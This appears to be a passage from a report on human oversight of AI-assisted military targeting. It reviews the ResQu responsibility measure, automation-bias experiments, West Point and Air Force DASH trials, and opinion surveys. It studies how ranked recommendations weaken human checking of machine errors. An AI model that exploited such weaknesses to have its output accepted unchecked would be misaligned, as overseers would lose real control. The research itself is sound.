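Error rates are useful only if somebody knows which candidates were wrong. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure that can do without this knowledge. It asks how much of the outcome the machine's output leaves undetermined:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, such as whether a vehicle comes under attack, and Y is the machine's output, such as whether the vehicle is on the list. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains for somebody who knows the machine's output. The score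 is 0 if the output completely determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome does not depend on the output.

Suppose that, on a typical day, the program lists twelve of forty vehicles, and the commander attacks four of the twelve and none of the others. She attacks one vehicle in ten, so H(Z) = 0.47. Unlisted vehicles are never attacked, so their entropy is zero. A listed vehicle has a one in three chance of attack, which gives an entropy of 0.92, and 30% of the vehicles are listed, so H(Z|Y) = 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28. The commander's share of the outcome is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), which is 59% before rounding the entropies. If she attacked eleven of the twelve, her share would be 15%, and if she attacked all twelve it would be 0. The calculation has to include the unlisted vehicles, because without them Y would never vary and her share would be 100% even if she approved nearly everything.

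Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model weapon in which the person and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of an object. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share fell below 20%. They concluded that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may contribute very little. The assumption of uncorrelated information also favours the person, since somebody who sees only the machine's data has less to add.

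The measure gives the same score to a person who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it, because the model ignores time. Yet in the example of the checker who reaches 400 candidates, there are 8 wrong attacks if each one needs approval and 68 if the checker can only veto.

A large share does not necessarily mean that the human is checking well, either. Suppose the program that listed 1,000 candidates also left another 1,000 objects off its list, and the army attacks none of the unlisted objects. The careful checker who approves 875 candidates has a share of 27%. A checker who rejected 125 candidates at random would have the same share but let through about 88 mistakes instead of 20. The share also depends on what counts as the machine's output, Y. If the commander always attacks the top four vehicles on the list, her share is 59% when Y records only whether a vehicle is listed,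 but 0% when Y also includes its rank.

### The experimental test

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the measure predicts. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors, deciding whether each rectangle they saw was an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classified the item as intact or defective.

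The lengths overlapped heavily for half the students, which made those students poor judges, while the other half had an easier task. Every student completed 100 trials with a weak machine, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The analysis used the last 50 trials with each machine. The predictions were for a perfectly rational person who made the best use of both sources.

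| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Poor judge | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Good judge | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good judge | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The poor judges with the strong machine took almost four times the predicted share. They overestimated their own ability, and their larger contribution made the results worse than if they had followed the light. A high human share therefore should not be a goal in itself.

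In a second experiment, thirty students who were poor judges used two strong machines. One machine's threshold was so low that it showed red for 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. The predicted human share was 73%, and the measured share was 85%. The other machine had a normal threshold, and the human share was again far higher than predicted, at 43% instead of 12%. A program that lists almost everything can therefore leave most of the choice to the person, if they have time to make it.

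Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This is less impressive than it sounds because it compares only six group averages, and a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far off, as the 12% prediction was for the poor judges. The task was also much easier to learn than targeting. Students had 30 seconds for each rectangle and found out immediately whether they were right, while a commander may wait weeks for that information or never get it. Most participants were engineering students, and Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the results may not apply to other people or to complex real settings.

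### Judging a single attack

The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot establish how responsible one commander was for one attack on a bus. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for single events. The first compares what the commander should have believed, given everything she knew, with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own alone. If the full evidence supports almost the same belief as the machine's information alone, her share of the responsibility is close to zero.

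The second measure rates how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best action open to her. It equals 1 if she chose the best action. If the expected benefit of attacking was one unit lower than that of waiting, attacking would rate about 0.37, but if an investigator made the units half as large, the same decision would rate about 0.14. Before using the number, an inquiry would have to agree on how to value a destroyed launcher against a dead passenger, which the parties often dispute.

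*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead bases responsibility on whether people working without the machine would have made the same mistake. If they would not have, the paper assigns responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the rule for referring cases to a person. If they would have, and the machine had referred the case, it assigns responsibility to the person who decided. For the attack on the bus, investigators would ask whether officers searching the road themselves would also have mistaken the bus for a troop carrier.

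The paper considers systems that decide alone when they are confident and consult a person only when they are not. It treats avoidable mistakes as cases the machine should have referred to a person. But at levels 2 and 3, the machine refers every attack. If the person would have recognised the bus on her own but accepted the label "troop carrier" because the program supplied it, then under the paper's rule the AI and the designer are to blame for not consulting her, even though they did consult her.

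## Laboratory experiments on options and recommendations

Since about 1990, psychologists have measured how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. They give people computer aids that are sometimes wrong, and vary how much the aid does before the person decides. Most of these experiments took place in simulated cockpits and control rooms, but they tested something close to the difference between levels 2 and 3, because some aids offered information or options and others recommended one answer.

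### Pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked thirty airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours flying commercial aircraft. Each spent about three hours on the study, half of it in training, and worked through the same four cases.

Ten pilots drew their routes on a map, and the computer only worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route unprompted at the start of each case. Drawing a route resembles selecting a target at level 1. The unprompted suggestion is close to level 3, except that the pilot could still draw his own route.

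The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose what the computer favoured. For the second and fourth cases, the count includes every pilot whose route went the same way round the storm as the computer's.

| Case | Computer's suggestion | Drew routes | Could ask for a route | Received a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland area to Chicago area | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
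| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Best direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Reasonable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The third case tested whether pilots would accept a bad recommendation. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it recommended an eastern route between two large thunderstorms that might well merge. A western route was safer. Four of the ten pilots who received the recommendation accepted it, while only one of those who drew their own routes chose the eastern route. The groups were small, and if the recommendation had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten.

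The first case gives stronger evidence that suggestions change choices, although the computer's route in that case was acceptable. Pilots who drew their own route had to plan it one leg at a time and zoom in on a junction close to the storm. Many then wondered whether the forecast might be wrong and stayed further north. Most of the others looked at the computer's finished route on a national map, thought it looked fine, and never examined the junction.

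Layton and colleagues reject laziness as an explanation for the pilots' choices in the third case. Nine of the ten who received the bad suggestion worked out routes in both directions, more than in either of the other groups. Several saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the western route, ruled that route out, and went back to the computer's route without questioning it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

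A commander at level 3 could make the same mistake. She doubts vehicle 17, looks at vehicle 9 instead, finds something wrong with it, and returns to vehicle 17 because it is the only proposal left. She has compared two vehicles but let her doubts rule out only vehicle 9. At level 2 the program would not single out vehicle 17 unless it ranked the options and put that vehicle first.

Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. In the second case, four of them went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the display that showed the winds. In the third case, one went round the storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route on his own because he picked each leg separately and never compared the two directions. Making people do all the work keeps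 them involved, but they can still miss what a computer would have found.

### Status and command

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared a display that only informs with one that recommends. Twenty-seven pilots each flew twenty simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do about it.

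Both displays helped when they were right, but pilots whose display was wrong did worse than pilots with no aid. Their performance suffered more with the command display, and more still when the type of icing was unfamiliar. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), pilots mostly went wrong by following the aid even though they could feel that the aircraft's behavior contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid can be assumed to be perfect.

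This supports using a program that informs over one that recommends, but it also shows that informing can do harm. A wrong status display showed pilots ice in the wrong place. The label "troop carrier" beside a picture of a bus is the same kind of status information, and it could mislead a commander at level 1 even though the software proposes no targets.

### Ranked lists and a single best choice

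The experiment closest to the choice between levels 2 and 3 used a simulated battlefield (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007). *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it.

The computer helped in one of four ways. It could list the possible pairs of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and leave the judgement to the participant. It could rank all the pairs from best to worst, show only the best three, or show only the best one. The recommendations were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

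Correct advice made people more accurate, and it helped most when the computer showed a single best choice. Recommendations also made decisions faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with the ranked list, the best three and the single choice, but not with the unranked list.

On the five-level scale, a ranked list of every pair belongs at level 2 and a single best choice at level 3. In this experiment, however, ranking the options was enough to cause harm, even when the computer showed all of them. This supports Sharkey's warning about ranked target lists. It also means an army could keep its commanders at level 2 and still lose much of the protection that level is meant to give. Manzey and colleagues summarise the experiment slightly differently, saying the loss was greatest with the single best choice, so level 3 may still be riskier.

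Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the result to how much work is left to the person. Someone given an unranked list must use the facts in view to work out how good each option is, whereas someone given a ranking already has the answer and may stop looking for alternatives. The same paper reports a similar outcome in an older experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990), in which people had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Imperfect advice harmed performance more when the computer recommended an identification than when it only gave information about the target.

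Wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. People who seldom see an aid fail have less reason to check it, which can cancel much of the benefit of better software. For example, if a program is wrong 40 times in 100 and its user catches half the mistakes, 20 get through. If an improved program is wrong only 20 times in 100 but the user has stopped checking, 20 still get through.

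Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude from these results that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level, but should leave people a real part in the decision unless the software is almost perfectly reliable. The advice about decisions is well supported, but the advice about information is doubtful for targeting, given how badly pilots did when a status display was wrong.

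### Checking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues got a result that does not fit the others. In a four-and-a-half-hour session, they trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When valves leaked or jammed or sensors broke, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair.

Fourteen students worked without an aid. Fourteen others used a program that named the cause of each fault. A third group of fourteen received both the diagnosis and a list of actions, which they had to carry out themselves. The program did everything for the remaining fourteen once they had confirmed its diagnosis and plan, as a weapon would at level 3. The program's users were told that it was very reliable but imperfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

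The program gave the right cause eighteen times in a row, then gave a wrong one. The students who used it made almost no mistakes while its answers were right.

| Aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair after confirmation | 5 of 14 |

Only one of the fourteen students without an aid got the same fault wrong, so the program misled many people who could probably have found the right answer alone. The amount of help made no significant difference to how many it misled. However, groups of fourteen could have revealed only a very large difference, and a smaller one may exist.

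Another explanation could also reconcile this with the battlefield experiment. All three of Manzey's aids, even the one that did the least, named one specific cause, while the unranked list gave people facts without a conclusion. Perhaps people are at risk of automation bias once a machine has given them an answer, and it matters less whether that answer is a diagnosis, a ranking or a recommended action. If so, the most important boundary for automation bias does not match any of the boundaries between the five levels.

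Of the eighteen students who followed the wrong diagnosis, eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare missing the mistake in this way to looking at something without seeing it.

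This weakens one possible safeguard, a rule requiring every commander to open the original image before choosing a target. The software could record that she opened it, but the record would show only that the image was on her screen. She might have only glanced at it because the labels on the last fifty images were correct.

Students also checked less completely when the checks were harder. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis. For the most difficult faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result, they completed 91.1% of the steps. The group with automatic repair skipped the most. In targeting, sending a drone is a harder check than looking again at the same picture.

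### Mixed results

In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, however, people did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and understood the situation better, but the overall result was only slightly better. A commander who adds her own candidates to a program's list may not choose better than one who uses the list unchanged.

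Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an aid that acted unless the person vetoed it, as at level 4, had one advantage over an aid that only made recommendations. People with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and later coped better when the aid stopped working, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the five-level scale. However, the veto came with a fixed time for checking, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice may also have affected the result.

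In eighteen experiments that varied how much a machine did, more automation usually improved people's performance while the machine worked and worsened it when the machine broke down and they had to carry on alone. On a scale from −1 (performance fell with every added step of automation) to 1 (performance rose with every added step), where 0 means no relation, the averages were 0.51 for normal work and −0.34 after a breakdown. The scale measures only the direction of each change, not its size.

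In six of the experiments, the machine's part ranged from analysing information to recommending or taking action. The averages were 0.68 and −0.90. The second is weaker evidence against recommendations than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. In one of those two, Manzey's, performance fell only among students whose program had also carried out the repairs. Students who received recommendations and acted on them improved, as did those who received only a diagnosis.

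*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates breakdowns from wrong advice, and links automation bias to incorrect advice rather than missing advice. A commander whose target list disappears from the screen knows that she has lost it, but if the list labels a bus as a troop carrier, there is no visible sign that something has gone wrong.

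In the experiments with pilots in icing, the air-defence task and the simulated battlefield, wrong advice harmed people's performance more when the machine recommended an action than when it only gave information. Manzey's students were the exception. These results are reasonable support for preferring level 2 if the list gives the commander facts to compare, but weak support if the list arrives already ranked.

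### What might help

The simplest remedy, warning people that the software makes mistakes, does not always prevent them from following its errors. Manzey's students were warned and told to check, and between a third and a half of each group still followed the wrong diagnosis.

Experiencing a mistake seems to work better than being warned about one. In earlier experiments with the same spacecraft task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training were more inclined to check it than people who had only been told it could. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. An army could use this by planting errors in exercises, such as a bus that the software labels as a launcher, and then showing officers which ones they had approved. The effect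 might fade after months of correct lists, in which case the exercises would have to continue.

Layton and colleagues proposed showing several good alternatives that differ in kind, such as the best route north of a storm and the best route south of it. A pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose between them. They did not test this, and warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one. Another reason for caution is that, in the battlefield experiment, showing people the best three options misled them much as showing only the best one did.

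Showing a commander the top entries in a ranking is not quite the same as showing her options that differ in kind. The top three entries may all be there because of the same error, such as a shape that the program always mistakes for a launcher. If the program instead showed her one suspected launcher, one supply truck and one vehicle that it could not classify, she would at least have to ask how they differ. It would take another experiment to find out whether this would help her catch mistakes.

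The pilots who drew their own routes thought about errors in the forecast that most of the others ignored, which suggests that a commander might gain from making a first choice before she sees the program's scores. Several of these pilots also forgot the wind, a mistake that later advice from the program could help correct. But none of them drew a route and then received a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have defended their own choice or dropped it. A commander might also have time to follow this procedure for twelve vehicles in an afternoon, but hardly for hundreds.

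Software can sometimes detect when its advice is likely to be poor. Layton and colleagues suggested that the flight planner should warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing storm, or withhold the route. For targeting, a program could withhold its label from any image taken at dusk if tests had shown that it confused buses with troop carriers in that light. This depends on somebody having already found the weakness. The flight planner's designers knew that it took forecasts literally, but did not foresee how this would affect pilots in the first case.

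Another approach, adaptive automation, changes how much the machine does as circumstances change, for example when the operator becomes overloaded. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that it improved performance, balanced operators' workload and helped them keep track of what was happening in simulated reconnaissance missions with several unmanned vehicles. Critics object that a system that changes its own role is harder to predict. This objection is serious for weapons. If the software moved a busy commander from choosing among twelve vehicles to approving one, it would lighten her work when she was least able to notice that her task had changed.

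### From the laboratory to a command post

Many of the participants in this research were students with little at stake. Manzey paid his student participants €70 each. Professional pilots with thousands of flight hours also followed bad advice, so the use of students is not enough reason to dismiss the results. But a pilot in a simulator knows that nobody will die. Real danger might make an officer check more carefully, or fear and haste might lead her to accept whatever the screen proposes. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

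The experiments were also short. Manzey's students saw their first wrong diagnosis after eighteen correct ones on the same day, whereas an officer may use a targeting program for months and see thousands of plausible entries. She might learn where it tends to fail, but only if somebody tells her when it has failed. In the spacecraft simulation, a light stayed red after a wrong repair, but an air strike on the wrong target may give no such signal.

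The experiments were easier than targeting in one respect, because the person could usually find the evidence against the machine's advice. People could draw the western route themselves or open the spacecraft's readings with a click, and pilots could feel how the ice was affecting the aircraft. A commander who sees only the image that misled the program has no such evidence, so she may catch a smaller share of its mistakes than people did in the laboratory.

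The aids were also simple by present standards. They gave a route, a ranking or the name of a fault, without reasons. A language model can supply a paragraph arguing that vehicle 17 is a launcher. A commander might notice a false statement in it and reject the target, or she might be convinced and stop looking at the picture. Experiments with a spacecraft's valves and a list of distances give little basis for guessing which is more likely.

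## Experiments with targeting tasks, and opinion surveys

The flight-planning experiment could not show whether people who choose before they see a program's answer are better protected from bad advice. Two later studies had people choose first in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, and then gave them advice. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy.

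### Friend or enemy

The 9,000 adults lived in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia, about a thousand in each. They learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out each time whether they were right. Then they saw ten more pictures, five easier and five harder, and had ten or seven seconds for each.

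After most of their first answers, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told that the adviser either had had "extensive testing and training" for this task or was still being tested and trained. They could then keep their answer or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the algorithm described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the one described as still being tested.

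A change of answer reveals something about a person's trust only when the advice contradicts her. There are two such cases.

| First answer | Advice | If she switches | If she keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Correct use of advice | Algorithm aversion |

Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. With only two possible answers, about half of the advice agreed with them, so the rate among people who faced a disagreement could have been up to twice as high. Even at that rate, people kept their first answer more often than not. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order of the steps contributed to this.

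The measure also misses the dangerous case in which the program makes the same mistake as the commander. If she takes a bus for a troop carrier and the program then gives it the same label, she has no reason to switch. The study would record no change, but the agreement may make her more certain that she is right.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects trust in it. They combined people's familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and their score on two quiz questions into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of switching after advice from an algorithm, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who think they understand AI but don't yet know where it fails. If they are right, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to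 trust AI too readily than no course would.

The top of that curve is based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Half of the advice was right, so switching less often isn't necessarily better. The accuracy of the switches is more informative. When people who had done badly during practice switched after algorithmic advice, they corrected a mistake about half the time if they knew little about AI, and nearly 70% of the time if they knew a lot.

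People's skill at the task also affected how often they switched. When an algorithm advised them, those who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The description of the algorithm's testing had a smaller effect of less than two percentage points. People followed the human analyst more often than the algorithm when the survey described the adviser as fully trained, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in training.

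A more serious problem is that participants were poor at the task. On average they identified 53% of the practice pictures correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system she believes is well tested, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair stand-in because fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice. But junior personnel would have trained for the job and would presumably do much better than chance.

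### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university, and the cadets performed better. The researchers counted errors only on the easier pictures, where people could check the advice against what they saw.

| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
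| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all answers after algorithmic advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all answers after algorithmic advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for automation bias because it covers only cases where the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and opinions about AI. The cadets' figure depends on only about twenty mistakes, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%. The civilians' range is 15.0% to 21.3%, so the difference between the groups is probably real.

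The last row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to take good advice. A simpler explanation, suggested by their counts, is that many people who appeared to reject right advice had probably been right from the start and had nothing to change. The 702 civilians each saw five easier pictures and received algorithmic advice on about 45% of them, which makes roughly 1,580 answers. The percentages are out of 1,592, so they seem to include even the answers where the advice agreed with the person. The advice was right in about half of these, or 800, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 of those as algorithm aversion.

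Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a case of outright refusal in an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. A pilot turned the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. But the West Point experiment provides little evidence of how common such aversion is.

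The cadets also paid attention to how the survey described the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still under way. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two, switching 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, but the cadets were responding to a description that had no connection with accuracy in this experiment. Relying on such descriptions would serve an officer well if her army tested its software honestly and told her the results, but could lead her to trust the software without good reason if the claim came only from a manufacturer's brochure.

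It is unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education helped. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on the quiz about AI. But once the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the analysis looked for a steady rise or fall, and the larger survey had found a curved relationship.

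Other differences between the groups could explain the result. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but people's readiness to trust an algorithm might. The cadets may also have concentrated harder because the invitation came from the director of a compulsory course.

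Participation was also voluntary. The director emailed 529 cadets, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 finished the survey. Cadets who finished it for so small a reward may be more conscientious than those who didn't. If so, the whole class would have followed wrong advice more often than the volunteers did.

Kahn and colleagues use cadets as a proxy for officers because many of the Army's senior leaders are West Point graduates and because cadets have already had basic military training. But a cadet in an introductory course on international relations has never run a targeting cell or had to give an answer to a waiting general. Experience could make an officer better at recognising a bus, or less inclined to check a program that she has seldom seen fail. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services.

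The cadets also decided alone, whereas an officer follows procedures that others wrote. Kahn and colleagues point out that if those procedures lead staff to trust a program too much, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation rather than from any individual's bias. An experiment that tests only individuals would not detect these mistakes.

As in the laboratory experiments, little was at stake, because the cadets earned their bonus for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. Participants also only had to label an aircraft, and people may change a label more readily than they would order an attack. Alternatively, the label may in effect determine whether the aircraft is attacked, because everyone who later sees "enemy" accepts it without question.

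Neither study compared levels 2 and 3 of the five-level scale, because participants judged one aircraft at a time rather than choosing among several. The studies apply to an earlier step, in which staff identify an object. They suggest that people who commit to a judgment first will reject much of the wrong advice they receive, and that capable, motivated people reject more of it.

### The Air Force's trials

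The U.S. Air Force has tested software with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. It calls the trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025, each lasting about two weeks and dealing with one part of the job. Companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for that part, often sitting beside the battle managers, and the Air Force then compared the results with those of people working without it.

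Henley's Air Force release, *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), contains the official figures for the first trial. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) has those for the second, and a later release by Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, has those for the third.

| Trial | Task | Speed | Number of options | Errors |
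|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Decide what could be done about an object, from attack to rescue | Decisions took a seventh of the time | Three times as many valid ones | About as many as people made |
| July | Match weapons to a target | Under ten seconds | Thirty times as many | About as many as people made |
| September | Draw up whole courses of action | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | No figure | 97% of the best tool's options were viable, against 48% of people's |

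The Air Force measured all of this itself. The 711th Human Performance Wing, a unit of its research laboratory, collected data on the operators' performance and workload in July. The officers who led the programme announced the main figures and called them initial results. The releases don't give the number of battle managers who took part or explain how the judges decided that an option was valid.

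Accounts of the July trial also differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said the software was sixteen times faster than people, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds and people took sixteen minutes, which would make it 120 times faster. He also said the software produced ten options to people's three, not thirty times as many. The two officers may have had different runs or measures in mind, but the software was much faster in all the accounts.

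The July software worked much like level 2. It gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons to choose from, often with a reason for the ranking. Somebody had already identified the target, so the trial tested the choice of weapon, not the choice of whom or what to attack. The April task came closer to target selection, because attack was one of several actions the software could recommend.

Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour. At about 300 per problem, or 100 a minute, no battle manager could read them all. In practice, people would see whichever solutions the software ranked highest. In the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues, ranking alone made people less accurate when the advice was wrong.

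Some of the advice in July was wrong. In one example Claude gave, the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target. Only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said that a single correction to the program would have raised the share above 90%. At 70%, a list of ten would contain three bad options on average. An experienced battle manager might spot the infrared weapon immediately, but one with forty other tasks might take the first entry.

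In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution about the software's apparently clear advantage in the September experiment. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, to solve within an hour. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants received about twenty pages of documents beforehand and often forgot or misremembered details.

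The software had the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had first adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its program could use them. The 97% is also the best score among several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. An army that bought one of the other tools might get a much worse result. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and that drawing up courses of action was only one of thirteen steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

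The September trial did not fully test whether the software had overcome its trouble with clouds. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so the organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. That is encouraging, but a proposal without invented facts can still be bad.

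None of the three sets of results shows how often people choosing from a list accepted a bad option or rejected a good one, which is the most important measure of how well they chose. The Air Force rated the options that people and software produced, but its figures don't show how well battle managers chose among them. A fair test would have planted known errors in the lists and counted how often people accepted them.

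The participants' comments cannot replace such a count. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in September, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more. She described some of its output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, which suggests that she was still correcting it. DefenseScoop reports that the reasons shown beside the rankings gave battle managers more confidence, but that confidence helps only if it is higher when the advice is better.

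The Air Force has continued the series. According to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), teams in July 2026 built tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action.

### What people say they would accept

Opinion surveys instead measure which arrangements people approve of. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, conducted by the polling company Ipsos in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three with lethal force and three without. Within each group, the software either supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted autonomously.

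Support was lower for lethal uses than for others and fell as the software did more on its own. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. Otherwise, people distinguished surprisingly little between the uses. The three lethal uses correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 5 of the five-level scale, so the strongest public unease begins near the line in the Geneva text between weapons that need a person's approval and weapons that do not. Public opinion does not divide as clearly along Amoroso and Tamburrini's stricter default, which separates choosing a target from approving one.

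That may be because respondents had no reason to think about the difference. People who accept lethal force with a human in the loop probably imagine an officer who studies the evidence and is free to refuse. They might answer differently if they were told that the officer had ten seconds for each target and a blurred photograph.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. People who object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but this objection had little to do with their views of the other uses. Support for military AI could therefore grow because people find chatbots useful at work, even though this wouldn't show that targeting software can distinguish civilian from military vehicles.

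Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity, perhaps because they expect rival countries to use it anyway. In the European countries, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

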